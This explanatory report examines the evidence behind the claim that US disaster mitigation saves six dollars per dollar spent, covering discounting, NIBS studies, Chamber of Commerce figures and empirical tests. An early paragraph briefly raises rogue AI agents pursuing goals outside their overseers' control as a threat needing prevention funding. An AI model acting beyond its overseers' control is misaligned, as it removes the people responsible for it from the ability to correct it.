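# Benefit–cost evidence for hazard mitigation, and whether it holds against adversaries that adapt

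## What does it mean to say that mitigation saves six dollars per dollar spent?

Hazard mitigation is spending before a harmful event to reduce the damage it does. Examples include raising a house above flood level, bolting it to its foundation against earthquakes, and fitting shutters against hurricanes. The US federal government funds much of this work through grants, and the most quoted estimate is that each grant dollar saves about six dollars.

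The figure comes from the National Institute of Building Sciences, which Congress chartered to bring together experts from construction, industry and government. Its fact sheet *Mitigation Saves* (2019) puts the cost of 23 years of federal grants at $27.4 billion and the savings at $157.9 billion. Most of those savings have not happened yet, because the total is an estimate of the losses that the protected buildings will avoid over their remaining decades, including property damage, deaths, injuries and lost business. The claim still appears in the news, for instance in Goodlede's *One dollar spent preparing for disasters can save six* (2026), a summary of a Yale Climate Connections story.

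A figure like that also appeals to people outside flood control who need money to prevent rare, expensive events. The cost of prevention is certain and immediate, while the benefit is that something doesn't happen. People worried about rogue AI agents (AI systems that pursue goals by their own actions, outside the control of the people responsible for them) have a harder case to make than most, because they have nothing like the long river records used to estimate how often floods occur. It is tempting for them to cite the claim that prevention pays six to one.

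A 2005 study found that one set of federal grants saved four dollars per dollar spent. *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (National Institute of Building Sciences, 2019, full report) complains that advocates went on to use that ratio for every kind of mitigation, despite explicit guidance not to. Applying a ratio for floods to terrorists, thieves or rogue AI agents is a bigger leap, because these can be adaptive adversaries, which observe defences and change their target, method, timing or effort in response. Whether the ratio still holds for them depends on how analysts calculate it.

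### The arithmetic for one building

The calculation starts from the expected annual loss, which is the yearly chance of each possible event times the loss it would cause, summed over all events. For example, a building beside a river might have a 2% chance each year of a flood that does $200,000 of damage. Its expected annual loss is 2% of $200,000, or $4,000. That figure is an average over many years. The owner pays nothing in most years and $200,000 in a year with a flood.

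Suppose the builder can spend an extra $18,000 to raise the floor high enough that floodwater has only a 0.2% chance of reaching it in any year. The expected annual loss drops to $400, saving $3,600 a year on average.

A real study has to deal with floods of every depth. Engineers at the National Institute of Building Sciences use a continuous version of the same sum:

EAL = V × ∫ (−dG/dx) × y(x) dx

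Here V is the value at risk, G(x) is the yearly rate at which floods exceed depth x, and y(x) is the share of the value that a flood of depth x destroys. The formula multiplies how often floods reach each depth by the damage they do at that depth, then adds up the results for all depths. The engineers calculate this for the building with and without the protection, and the difference is the yearly saving.

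The next step is to compare savings spread over decades with a cost paid today. A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future savings for this purpose. At 2.2%, the $3,600 saved in year 50 counts as about $1,200 today. At 7% it counts as about $120. Adding up T years of equal savings S at a discount rate r gives a geometric series, and the series collapses into the standard annuity formula:

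Present value = S/(1 + r) + S/(1 + r)² + … + S/(1 + r)ᵀ = S × (1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ) / r

The benefit–cost ratio is the present value of the losses that analysts expect a measure to avoid, divided by its cost. Over 50 years the raised building comes out like this:

| Discount rate | Present value of savings | Cost | Benefit–cost ratio | Savings minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $108,500 | $18,000 | 6.0 | $90,500 |
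| 3% | $92,600 | $18,000 | 5.1 | $74,600 |
| 7% | $49,700 | $18,000 | 2.8 | $31,700 |

(The institute's own formula discounts continuously, with e⁻ʳᵀ in place of (1 + r)⁻ᵀ. That moves the 6.0 to 6.1.)

The river and the building are the same in every row. The 2.2% rate is the institute's estimate of the cost of borrowing after inflation, and the 3% and 7% rates come from the White House Office of Management and Budget. The assumed lifetime also matters, though less when the rate is high. If the raised building lasts 75 years, the lifespan the institute uses, the ratio rises to 7.3 at 2.2% but barely changes at 7%, because at that rate savings so far in the future count for almost nothing.

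The choice of discount rate affects which real projects get money. Federal law requires mitigation grants to be cost-effective, which RAND explains means, in practice, a benefit–cost ratio of at least 1. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which awards most of these grants, applies that test. According to FEMA's *Benefit-Cost Analysis* page, the budget office raised the discount rate from 3.1% back to 7% in April 2025. The Association of State Floodplain Managers told its members in *FEMA Rolls Back BCA Rates for Mitigation Projects* that the new rate applied to every project still without an award on April 8 of that year. The rate was still in force in April 2026, when the consultancy Tidal Basin (2026) warned applicants that they would need to show stronger and more immediate benefits. The invented building would still pass easily, but a project with 50 years of even savings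 and a ratio of 1.8 under the old rate now scores just under 1 and fails.

The headline ratio of six is less sensitive to the discount rate than the building's ratio of six. At 7%, the ratio for federal grants falls only to about 4, because the institute discounts money but not deaths, injuries or cases of post-traumatic stress, which make up 43% of the grants' estimated benefit. A death prevented in 60 years counts the same as one prevented tomorrow. This is a defensible choice, but it is an ethical one, and anyone who uses the ratio is relying on it.

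### An average over many futures

The 6.0 is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, so an individual owner may save more or less than that. Over 50 years there is about a 40% chance that the river never rises to a level between the old floor and the new one, in which case the $18,000 prevents no damage. There is a 60% chance that the extra height prevents at least one loss of $200,000. Preventing a single loss in year one saves about eleven times the cost, while preventing one in year 50 saves less than four times the cost at the 2.2% discount rate.

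A government that pays for mitigation on thousands of buildings along many different rivers can expect savings near the average, but the owner of a single building can't. The owner may also sell the building long before a flood, and the ratio counts the savings no matter who in society receives them. The National Institute of Building Sciences warns that a decision-maker cannot learn from the ratio alone how likely the measure is ever to be needed.

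The warning matters more as events become rarer and larger. A second building might have a 0.02% yearly chance of a $20 million loss, which an $18,000 measure would cut to 0.002%. The expected saving is again $3,600 a year and the ratio is again 6.0, but the measure has less than a 1% chance of preventing a loss in 50 years. The owner could go 50 years without a loss and learn almost nothing about whether the estimate was right.

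Errors in the estimate also directly affect the ratio. If the true chances, with and without the measure, are a tenth of what the owner assumed, the ratio falls from 6 to 0.6 and the measure costs more than it saves. Engineers can check the assumed frequency of river floods against gauge records. For a catastrophe that has never happened, someone has to estimate the frequency by judgement, and giving the ratio to a decimal place can make it look better supported than it is.

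### The size of the saving and the return on the next dollar

A ratio also leaves out scale. Net benefit, which is savings minus cost, is usually the better guide to which project does the most good, and it can rank projects in the opposite order. For the raised building, it is $90,500 at 2.2%. *Mitigation Saves* (2020), a later fact sheet from the National Institute of Building Sciences, estimates that building one foot above the expected flood level costs $90 million for each year of new construction and saves $550 million, or six to one. Raising buildings further, to as much as five feet, costs about another $900 million and saves another $4.2 billion, or roughly five to one. The extra feet have a lower ratio but about seven times the net benefit, so someone who funded only the best ratios would stop at one foot and give up more than $3 billion in net benefit.

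The opposite mistake is to see a good average and assume that more spending will do as well. Suppose a further $18,000 would lift the raised building high enough to cut the yearly chance again, from 0.2% to 0.02%. This is the same tenfold reduction for the same price, but there is little expected loss left to remove. The additional saving is $360 a year, worth about $10,900 over 50 years at 2.2%, so the second $18,000 returns only 60 cents on the dollar. The two steps together cost $36,000 and save about $119,400, a ratio of 3.3. Anyone who looked only at that average would approve both steps, although stopping after the first would leave society about $7,100 better off.

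The average return is total savings divided by total cost. The marginal return is the savings from the next dollar spent, and it is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to spend more. When the institute's engineers study new construction, they use the marginal return. They raise the standard step by step and stop at the last step that still pays for itself, which they call the incrementally efficient maximum. The six-to-one figure for federal grants, by contrast, is an average over grants already made, and the researchers suspect that those grants went to the riskiest existing buildings. If so, the next billion dollars should return less than six to one, perhaps a good deal less, because the worst cases have already been funded. The average does not show how much less, for floods or for any other threat.

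### What the calculation assumes about the river

All of these complications apply to floods, and analysts have ways to deal with them. The arithmetic also depends on another assumption, one that flood engineers hardly need to think about.

When the engineers compare a building with and without protection, they change y(x), the damage that a given depth of water does, but not G(x), how often the water reaches that depth. In the example, raising the floor cut the chance of a damaging flood from 2% to 0.2%, but the river still rises as often and as high as before. The National Institute of Building Sciences lets the hazard change over time where it can, for instance as the sea rises, but not because someone has built a defence.

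This is close to true for natural hazards, and where it is false, the estimates may understate the benefit of mitigation. The institute's researchers point out that if new houses near wildland resist fire, their older neighbours should also burn less often, much as vaccinating some people protects others. They left that benefit out of their totals.

The $3,600 a year is a saving to society only if raising the building leaves its neighbours' expected losses unchanged. The six-to-one ratio therefore assumes that the yearly chance of a flood at every other building does not depend on who has raised theirs. This assumption does not need stating for a river, but a burglar who finds one house locked can try the house next door.

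## What have the studies of natural hazards found?

Benefit–cost ratios should be easiest to trust for natural hazards, which can't switch targets as a burglar can. Most of the US evidence comes from two studies by the National Institute of Building Sciences, from 2005 and 2019. The larger figures now cited, such as $13 or $33 saved per dollar spent, start from the institute's estimate of $6.

### The 2005 study for Congress

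In 1999 a House committee told FEMA to fund an independent study of the savings from mitigation. The committee's members already believed that mitigation works and wanted to measure how well.

Researchers at the National Institute of Building Sciences studied grants that FEMA made under three programmes between 1993 and 2003 to limit damage from floods, wind and earthquakes. Some grants paid for physical work, such as raising houses or buying out those in a floodplain. Others paid for planning, such as assessing a town's risks or persuading it to adopt stronger building codes.

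The researchers could not analyse every grant in detail, so they took a sample. They grouped the grants by hazard and type, ranked each group by cost, and cut the ranking into bins with roughly equal total cost, so one bin might hold a single very expensive project and another dozens of cheap ones. They then drew one grant at random from each bin. This made expensive projects more likely to be sampled, which makes sense because most of the money went to them. Their tests showed that this method gave more accurate totals than giving every grant an equal chance.

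The researchers estimated that the grants, which cost $3.5 billion, would save $14 billion, or $4 for every dollar spent. Flood grants returned about $5 per dollar, wind grants $4 and earthquake grants $1.50. The researchers also expected the grants to prevent more than 220 deaths and almost 4,700 injuries over about 50 years.

According to a separate calculation for the federal budget alone, each dollar spent on these grants should save the Treasury about $3.65 in disaster relief and lost tax revenue. This saving is not additional to the four dollars, because disaster relief moves money from taxpayers to victims and so cancels out in a total for society as a whole.

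The researchers also visited eight communities and concluded that the four-to-one ratio was probably too low, because a federal grant often led local people to pay for more mitigation themselves. This evidence is weaker because it rests partly on interviews, and nobody can observe what those communities would have done without the grants.

According to FEMA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), people have cited the 4:1 figure thousands of times, in scholarly journals, congressional testimony and elsewhere.

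### From a hazard curve to a saving

The 2019 study added wildfire, grants from two more federal agencies, and mitigation that private owners pay for. Its core method is the same for every hazard and is easiest to follow through the example of a house beside a river.

The engineers begin with an inventory of the buildings a flood could damage, recording each one's location, replacement cost, number of storeys and ground-floor height. They then need the two curves from the formula for expected annual loss. The hazard curve G(x) gives how often water exceeds each depth, and the damage function y(x) gives how much damage it does at that depth. For earthquakes the hazard curve uses the strength of shaking instead of depth, and for storms it uses wind speed. Most flood damage functions come from the US Army Corps of Engineers. FEMA's loss-estimation software, Hazus, combines the inventory with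 the two curves.

Here is an invented example, for a $300,000 house with a 2% yearly chance of water above the ground floor:

| Water above the floor | Chance each year | Share of value destroyed | Repair cost | Contribution to expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 foot | 1.0% | 15% | $45,000 | $450 |
| 1 to 3 feet | 0.6% | 30% | $90,000 | $540 |
| 3 to 6 feet | 0.3% | 50% | $150,000 | $450 |
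| Over 6 feet | 0.1% | 75% | $225,000 | $225 |
| Total | 2.0% | | | $1,665 |

The second column comes from the hazard curve and the third from the damage function. A buyout, in which the government buys and demolishes the house, avoids the whole $1,665 a year. Over 75 years at the institute's 2.2% discount rate, those savings are worth about $61,000 today.

Repairs are only part of the loss. The National Institute of Building Sciences also counts:

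- deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress disorder
- hotel bills and other living costs for people who have to move out
- income that damaged businesses lose, and the knock-on losses to their suppliers and customers
- the loss of services from damaged fire stations, hospitals and other public buildings
- insurers' overheads and profit
- urban search and rescue
- environmental damage, in a few cases

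It leaves out family photographs, pets, local culture and most harm to ecosystems, because nobody has a good way to price them. In the institute's estimate for federal flood grants, property made up 65% of the benefits. If property made up the same share for the invented house, the total benefit would be about $94,000.

Finally, the researchers scale up the savings. If the sampled projects make up a thousandth of national spending on that kind of mitigation, the researchers multiply the savings by a thousand.

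Some steps in these estimates are well measured, and others are close to guesses. Strapping a water heater to the wall so that it doesn't topple in an earthquake has one of the highest ratios in the study, at 24:1. The strap costs $20 and takes two hours to fit. Almost all of the benefit comes from preventing fires, because a toppled heater can break a gas line. The engineers assumed that 0.84% of toppled heaters start a fire. They had two estimates of the damage per fire, $270,000 if there are enough fire engines to go round and $45 million if there aren't, and used the geometric mean, about $3.5 million. With the lower figure, the ratio would fall to roughly 2. The strap still looks worth buying, but the 24 is mostly a result of how the engineers combined the two estimates.

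### The results by strategy

The National Institute of Building Sciences reports five main benefit–cost ratios, one for each type of mitigation spending. It declined to combine them into a single number because of how the earlier 4:1 ratio had been used.

| | Adopting current codes | Exceeding codes | Retrofitting buildings | Retrofitting utilities and transport | Federal grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
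| River flood | 6:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 | 8:1 | 7:1 |
| Hurricane surge | – | 7:1 | – | – | – |
| Wind | 10:1 | 5:1 | 6:1 | 7:1 | 5:1 |
| Earthquake | 12:1 | 4:1 | 13:1 | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Wildfire | – | 4:1 | 2:1 | – | 3:1 |
| Overall | 11:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 | 4:1 | 6:1 |
| Cost | $1 billion a year | $4 billion a year | $520 billion | $0.6 billion | $27 billion |
| Savings | $13 billion a year | $16 billion a year | $2,200 billion | $2.5 billion | $160 billion |

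The costs in the first two columns are for one year of new construction. Strengthening a building during construction is much cheaper than doing it later, and code improvements since 1990 have added only about 1% to construction costs.

The 11:1 benefit–cost ratio compares buildings that meet the 2018 model codes with buildings designed to the standards of about 1990. A town that enforces a 2012 code already has most of that benefit, so it would gain less by updating. The ratio also varies by location. For earthquake provisions, it is 32:1 in San Bernardino County, California, and 3:1 in Portland, Oregon.

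The 4:1 ratio for exceeding codes is an average over places that the researchers selected because the extra spending pays for itself there. For earthquakes, building stronger than the code requires was worth the money in about 400 of roughly 3,100 counties. For wildfire, the stricter code was worth the money in about 10,000 of the 47,870 census blocks they examined. A rule applied nationwide would have a lower ratio.

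The figure for retrofitting existing buildings covers 15 measures whose returns vary widely. Strengthening apartment blocks with a weak, open ground floor returns 12:1, and buying out old houses in floodplains returns over 6:1, while raising those houses on taller foundations returns only 2:1. The wildfire figure depends heavily on the cost of the work. Retrofitting 2.5 million homes would save about $430 billion, but the researchers could only narrow the cost to between $53 billion and $240 billion. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 2:1 to 8:1, and they used the lower figure.

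The 4:1 ratio for utilities and transport comes from 13 cases, not a representative sample. Twelve were grants from the Economic Development Administration (an agency of the US Commerce Department) with enough data to analyse, and the other was a Californian programme to strengthen highway bridges.

### What the six-to-one for federal grants rests on

The evidence behind this ratio varies a lot in quality from one hazard to the next.

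Flood grants account for $82 billion of the $158 billion in savings. That $82 billion is extrapolated from five buyout projects in Indiana, Oklahoma, Georgia (two) and Wisconsin, which together cost less than $10 million. Their benefit–cost ratios were 9.6, 9.6, 2.3, 1.4 and 12.5. The average is 7, with a standard error of 2, so the true ratio for all flood grants could easily be 4 or 10. If it were 5, as in the 2005 study, the overall ratio for grants would be about 5 instead of 6.

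The higher ratios also imply a great deal of flooding. For a buyout to return 7:1 over 75 years at a 2.2% discount rate, the house must lose an average of about 19% of its purchase cost every year. The invented house above loses less than 1%. Some cheap houses flood every few years and could plausibly lose that much, and a sensible programme would buy those first. But the cost records may also have gaps. The National Institute of Building Sciences noticed that one grant in Georgia cost more than three times as much per building as the grants in Indiana and Oklahoma. It suspected that the Georgia records left out some buildings, which would make Georgia's ratio too low. The same difference could instead mean that the Indiana and Oklahoma records left out some of the cost, which would make their ratios too high.

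Wind grants cost $13.6 billion and save an estimated $70 billion, but 89% of the savings come from avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. The researchers value each death prevented at $9.5 million. Many of the grants paid for tornado shelters, which do little to protect property. The remaining benefits come to about $8 billion, or 60 cents per dollar spent, so wind grants are a good way to save lives but shouldn't be expected to pay for themselves in cash. A school gymnasium that doubles as a shelter returns 8:1, because the only added cost is strengthening the building. A small shelter in a large park does worse, because hardly anyone is near enough to use it for much of the year.

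The earthquake figure is 2.6:1 before rounding, from a sample of 23 projects. Work on electrical substations, hospitals and fire stations averaged 4.5:1, schools 1.7:1, and government offices and other miscellaneous buildings about 1:1. Wildfire grants totaled only $56 million. For 21 of the 25 in the sample, the researchers had no project-specific estimate and assigned a ratio based on location alone. A few projects with very high ratios raised the wildfire average to 3:1, although 15 of the 25 had ratios below 1.

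The ratio rose from 4:1 in 2005 to 6:1 in 2019 after the researchers changed what they counted, so the rise does not mean that the grants got better. They now count savings over 75 years instead of 50, which adds about 21% at their discount rate, and they include more kinds of benefit. When they went back to 50 years for earthquakes and left out the value of services from damaged public buildings, the new ratio fell to 1.43, almost exactly the 2005 figure for earthquakes. This is reassuring about the consistency of the method, but it also shows how far the answer depends on what analysts decide to include.

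The return also varies between states. Stauffer's article *USA* puts the savings from grants between 1993 and 2016 at nearly $7 per dollar in Kansas and just over $3 in California, presumably because more of California's money went to earthquake mitigation.

The Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for the 2019 report. The National Institute of Building Sciences lists the funders of earlier editions as FEMA, the Economic Development Administration, the International Code Council, the Insurance Institute for Business and Home Safety, the American Institute of Architects and the National Fire Protection Association. Several of these funders have a stake in the results. The three federal agencies award the grants behind the 6:1 ratio, the International Code Council writes the codes behind the 11:1 ratio, and the insurers' institute runs the hurricane standard that the study recommends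 for new coastal homes. The researchers describe the sponsors' role as supplying data and expertise, and 24 outside experts reviewed the work. The funding alone doesn't show that the results are biased, and the institute has published enough of its working for a reader to find the weak points, such as the five buyouts, which come from its own tables.

### Where $13 and $33 come from

In June 2024 the US Chamber of Commerce, which lobbies for American businesses, and the insurer Allstate announced that each dollar spent on preparation saves $13. The Chamber's *2024 Climate Resiliency Report* (2024) adds $6 saved on damage and cleanup to $7 in economic losses that a community avoids while it recovers. The analysts estimated the $7 themselves but assumed the $6, calling it an accepted ratio.

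The $7 is the median economic saving per dollar spent across 25 hypothetical disasters, each striking a particular city. One is a hurricane that does $130 billion of damage in Miami. The cost of halving that damage was calculated by dividing the $65 billion saved by six, which gives $10.8 billion. A model of the regional economy was then used to estimate jobs, population, income and production after the storm, with and without the spending. In Miami the spending preserves $26 billion of production, or $2.40 per dollar spent. The figure is about $8 for a tornado in Nashville and about 50 cents for a wildfire near Santa Fe.

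The institute multiplies each loss by the chance that it will happen, whereas the Chamber's analysts assume that the disaster happens. Their figure estimates how much a city such as Miami would benefit from having prepared if a major hurricane hit. This is useful to know, but a city deciding whether to prepare also needs to know how likely the hurricane is.

The sum also has problems. Nobody has shown that the institute's six-to-one average can be used to work out what it costs to halve the damage from a particular storm. About $2.50 of the six dollars is the value of avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress, not damage or cleanup. The institute also counts direct and indirect business interruption, so the six dollars probably already include some of the lost production in the Chamber's seven.

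The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's follow-up report, *Beyond the Payoff* (2025), goes further, with the headline that each dollar *not* invested can cost a community up to $33. Its analysts assume that a disaster strikes in 2035 and compare a community that spent enough over the previous decade to halve the damage with one that cut its spending. They add the extra damage to the extra loss of production, then divide by the gap in spending. For a hurricane of about $100 billion, that is $60 billion of damage plus $13.2 billion of lost production, divided by $9.3 billion, or about $7.84 per dollar.

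| Disaster in 2035 | Cost per dollar not invested |
|---|---|
| Hurricane | $7.84 |
| Wildfire | $21.87 |
| Tornado | $25.15 |
| Flood | $25.44 |
| Drought | $32.72 |

The $33 figure is therefore the result for drought, the highest of the five. The institute never studied drought, and the Chamber's analysts acknowledge that they applied its six-to-one ratio to drought only as a rough approximation.

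The drought figure also depends on a surprisingly large loss from a small spending cut. The community that cuts its spending does so by just $1 million over ten years, yet it loses $570 million more in production than one that maintains current spending. At six dollars of damage per dollar of spending, that cut should add about $6 million of damage. The method section does not explain the difference. Comparing high investment with *current* spending avoids the problem and gives a drought figure of about $21.

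Even the $21 saving depends on the drought happening. If a community has a one-in-ten chance of such a drought during the life of the protection, its expected saving is about $2 per dollar spent, which may still be a good investment but is far below the headline figure.

### How the figures are used in policy

FEMA uses benefit–cost ratios to test individual projects. Otherwise, the ratios enter policy through advocates, who quote the national averages to argue for bigger budgets. The Chamber's 2025 report, for example, warns that governments may cut funding for preparedness.

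The dispute over FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities programme (BRIC) is a recent test of how much the average benefit–cost ratios influence policy. BRIC began in 2020 and pays for mitigation before disasters. In April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending the programme and cancelling outstanding applications, and called it wasteful and ineffective. A group of states sued in July. In August a federal judge in Massachusetts, Richard Stearns, barred FEMA from spending the money on other things while the case continued. In December he ruled that ending the programme was unlawful and ordered FEMA to reverse the decision.

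The case depended on whether FEMA had the legal power to end the programme. The six-to-one ratio could not have settled whether BRIC was wasteful, because the grants in the 2019 study were made before BRIC existed and went to buildings. BRIC also pays to protect roads, water systems and power supplies, for which the closest evidence is the institute's 13 case studies, with a benefit–cost ratio of 4:1.

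## Do the savings hold up when checked against actual disasters?

The ratios cited so far are predictions. The National Institute of Building Sciences used engineers' models to estimate what buildings would lose over 75 years with and without protection. A few economists have instead studied past storms and fires to see whether protected places lost less.

Nobody can observe what a protected house would have lost without its protection, so economists need a comparison, such as a similar unprotected house or the same county in years when it had less money to spend. Each study's reliability depends mostly on whether that comparison is fair.

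### Houses under stricter codes

The most convincing evidence comes from comparing neighbouring houses in the same disaster. Baylis and Boomhower (2021), in *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters*, collected records on 55,408 single-family homes inside the boundaries of 112 wildfires in California and four other western states. The fires destroyed 39% of the homes. California had tightened its rules on roofs in the mid-1990s, after a fire in Oakland killed 25 people, and added rules on walls, vents, windows and decks in 2008.

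Baylis and Boomhower compared houses of different ages on the same street in the same fire, so the houses faced much the same flames, wind and fire crews. A house built in 2008 or later was about 16 percentage points less likely to burn down than one built in 1990, a 40% reduction. In places without wildfire codes, newer houses did hardly any better than old ones, which suggests that the codes explain most of the improvement. The published version, *Mandated versus Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Baylis and Boomhower, 2026), reaches the same conclusion about the codes.

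Whether the rules are worth their cost depends on how often fires come. The yearly chance of fire at which a house's protection just pays for itself is:

p = m / (τ × L × A)

Here m is the extra cost of building to the code, $15,660 in the main estimate. L is the total loss when a house burns, about $978,000 including contents, temporary housing and clean-up. A is the present value of $1 a year for 40 years at a 5% discount rate, which is about 18. τ is how much the measures cut the chance that a fire destroys the house. The codes cut it by 13 percentage points on average, after allowing for the small improvement in places without codes. Since about a third of owners take the measures anyway, Baylis and Boomhower divide by two-thirds to get an effect of about 20 points for a house that takes them only because of the code. The formula then gives a yearly chance of about 0.45%, or one fire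 every 220 years.

The second column of percentages below puts the 2.2% rate and 75-year life from the National Institute of Building Sciences into the same formula.

| Work | Cost | Break-even yearly chance of fire (5%, 40 years) | Break-even yearly chance of fire (2.2%, 75 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New house, low estimate | $7,868 | 0.23% | 0.11% |
| New house, main estimate | $15,660 | 0.45% | 0.22% |
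| New house, high estimate | $29,429 | 0.85% | 0.41% |
| Full retrofit of an existing house | $62,760 | 1.8% | 0.88% |

Baylis and Boomhower conclude that full retrofits are worth their cost only in areas of extreme hazard. A few California zip codes have an annual hazard above 2%, but most are far below that. The institute is more optimistic, expecting benefits of at least twice the cost from retrofitting 2.5 million homes. Differences in the discount rate and lifespan explain part of the gap.

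The fires show only how much the code helps once a fire arrives. The estimate of how likely one is to arrive still comes from a US Forest Service model, and such models should be checked more than they are. *Disaster Risk*, a September 2026 report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that FEMA did not consistently test how much its National Risk Index, which scores communities across the country, depends on choices of method. Those choices can make the index overstate or understate a hazard.

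### Florida's hurricane code

After Hurricane Andrew exposed decades of poor construction in 1992, Florida adopted a strict building code that applied to new homes from 2002. Simmons, Czajkowski and Done (2018), in *Economic Effectiveness of Implementing a Statewide Building Code*, used ten years of insurance payments to estimate that the code cut windstorm losses by up to 72%. They put the savings at $6 per dollar of added construction cost, with a payback period of about eight years.

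The code's six-to-one ratio matches the one for federal grants only by coincidence, since those grants paid for different work. It also depends on savings beyond the ten years of data, which ran from 2001 to 2010, according to The Journalist's Resource. If the code repays its cost in eight years, it needs about 48 years at the same pace to repay it six times, before any discounting. Several hurricanes struck Florida in 2004 and 2005, and then none did until 2016. An economist who measured only the quiet years would have found much smaller savings from the same houses.

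A newer study by David Wolf and Kenji Takeuchi finds a smaller effect. They used drone and satellite images of more than a million Florida homes to find the blue tarpaulins put over damaged roofs after Hurricane Irma in 2017, and compared homes built just before and just after the code took effect. The newer homes were 22% less likely to suffer wind damage, and the damage was about 27% less severe, according to Kobe University's *Image analysis of blue-tarped rooftops underscores the effectiveness of stronger building codes* (2026). These figures probably overlap. The severity regression in the online appendix to their paper, *Are Building Codes an Effective Adaptation to Wind Risk?*, includes undamaged homes, so the 27% seems to be the fall in average damage per home, not a further saving on top of the 22%.

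Differences between the two studies help explain the gap between 27% and 72%. Simmons and colleagues compared homes from different decades, so their figure may include every improvement in building over that time. Wolf and Takeuchi isolate the change in the code, but their satellite images miss most small tarpaulins, which biases their estimate towards zero. Their estimate also comes from a single storm, Irma.

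The code cost about $4,930 per home and, by a rough estimate, saved about $440 per home in Irma, so it would take about 11 such storms to recover the cost. Outside the counties that already had a stricter local code, about 6.8% of homes built shortly before the change suffered wind damage. Cutting that by 22% spares 1.5 homes in every hundred. The estimate assumes that damage costs about $29,400 per home, which is how much less unrepaired homes sold for than undamaged ones. It leaves out the cost of moving out during repairs, and the code would save much more per home in a more violent hurricane. The economic case for the code therefore depends on how often storms worse than Irma occur.

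House prices give another check, because they reflect what buyers think protection is worth. Wolf and Takeuchi found that before Irma, buyers paid about 1.7% more for homes built to the new code. At the average sale price of $283,000, that is about $4,800, almost exactly what the code cost. *Wildfire risk and home prices* (2026) reports a similar result for California, where the premium roughly equals the cost of a basic set of fire protections. Buyers therefore valued protection at about one dollar per dollar spent, far below the institute's 10:1 for wind codes. But buyers may underestimate the danger, and they have no reason to pay for savings that go to insurers, neighbours or taxpayers.

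### Grants and a county's later losses

Other economists have studied counties instead of individual houses, asking whether counties that received more mitigation money later lost less. This comes closer to testing the whole benefit–cost calculation, because it includes how often disasters actually happened.

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra matched federal spending to disaster damage and presidential election results in 3,141 US counties. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for nationwide differences between years. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness spending prevents more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle, and about $15 in total.

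Healy and Malhotra's estimate is higher than the institute's six dollars, and the savings come much sooner. At the institute's discount rate, a grant that returns 6:1 evenly over 75 years yields about 16 cents per dollar each year, or 66 cents in four years. Healy and Malhotra's estimate is more than ten times that, even though it covers only damage and the institute's figure includes deaths and injuries. Both results favour mitigation, but they can't both be right about the same kind of spending. Some of the difference may come from what the money bought, since Healy and Malhotra's preparedness category includes firefighter training and emergency planning, which can start to help at once.

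The method may also overstate the savings from mitigation. Mitigation money often arrives after a disaster, and unusually bad years tend to be followed by milder ones with or without a grant. Disaster relief also arrives after disasters, so it provides a partial check. Healy and Malhotra found that relief did not reduce later damage, which suggests that counties were not simply returning to normal.

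They also found that voters reward the president's party for relief but not for preparedness. If politicians respond to that, they will leave good projects unfunded, which might explain how returns this high could last.

Davlasheridze, Fisher-Vanden and Klaiber (2017), in *The effects of adaptation measures on hurricane induced property losses*, found that a 1% increase in FEMA's yearly spending on mitigation and warnings reduces hurricane damage by 0.21%. The same increase in spending on recovery and clean-up reduces it by 0.12%.

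The benefit–cost ratio these percentages imply depends on how much damage there is to prevent. Suppose a county gets $1 million a year for mitigation and hurricanes do $20 million of damage a year. An extra 1% costs $10,000 and saves 0.21% of $20 million, or $42,000, a return of 4.2:1. If the damage is only $3 million a year, the same $10,000 saves only $6,300. The extra spending breaks even when yearly damage is about 4.8 times yearly mitigation spending.

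An early draft, *The Effects of Adaptation Measures on Hurricane Induced Property Losses* (Davlasheridze, 2013), compares mitigation measures using records from 864 counties between 1989 and 2009. Counties that effectively enforced their building codes lost about $2 million less on average. Planning, public awareness and warning systems did the most to reduce losses, while large structural projects were associated with higher losses.

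### Reasons to adjust the ratios downwards

Evidence from real disasters supports the claim that mitigation reduces damage, but it doesn't establish a benefit–cost ratio of six. There are several reasons to think modelled ratios tend to be too high.

The approval test is one possible source of overestimated savings. A project usually needs an estimated benefit–cost ratio of at least 1 to win a federal grant, so applicants whose estimates err on the high side are more likely to get the money. Suppose every proposed project would return $1 per dollar spent, but errors make half of them look like 2:1 and the other half like 0.5:1. FEMA would fund only the first half, and their files would show an average return of $2 per dollar when the real return is $1. The institute's researchers recalculated the savings from funded projects, but they worked from grant records, so some of these errors may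 remain in their estimates.

Some projects lose money even if mitigation pays off on average. *Ancestry, Diversity, and Investment in Hazard Mitigation* (2021) cites a protective dune that returned about 65 cents per dollar, judging by the rise in price of the houses behind it.

A large part of the total can also depend on how analysts value lives. Wind grants, for instance, cost $13.6 billion, and the institute credits them with $62 billion in benefits from avoided deaths, injuries and post-traumatic stress. Without those benefits, the grants return $8 billion, or about 60 cents per dollar.

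The $62 billion looks too high. Spread over 75 years without discounting, it comes to about $830 million a year. The institute values each prevented death at $9.5 million, so this equals about 87 prevented deaths a year. Tornadoes kill roughly 70 people a year in the United States. The comparison is loose because the $62 billion also includes avoided injuries and trauma, and the grants cover hurricanes too. Still, shelters that serve a small part of the population seem unlikely to prevent harm on that scale.

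But the grants need only $5.6 billion of the $62 billion, or about 9%, to break even. That is equivalent to preventing eight deaths a year, which is much easier to believe. So wind grants probably pay for themselves, but the 5:1 ratio is a poor guide to the margin.

Earthquake grants depend less on a single benefit. Avoided property damage alone doesn't cover their cost, but avoided property damage and casualties together do. The largest benefit, $1.9 billion for keeping public services running, is also one of the hardest to price. Without it, the benefit–cost ratio falls from 2.6 to about 1.7.

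### Reasons to adjust them upwards

Other errors understate the savings. The National Institute of Building Sciences did not count the protection that one fire-resistant house gives to the next. Baylis and Boomhower have since found that when a neighbour less than 10 metres away has built to the code, a house's chance of burning down in a wildfire falls by about 2.5 percentage points. Four such neighbours would lower the break-even chance of fire from 0.45% a year to 0.27%.

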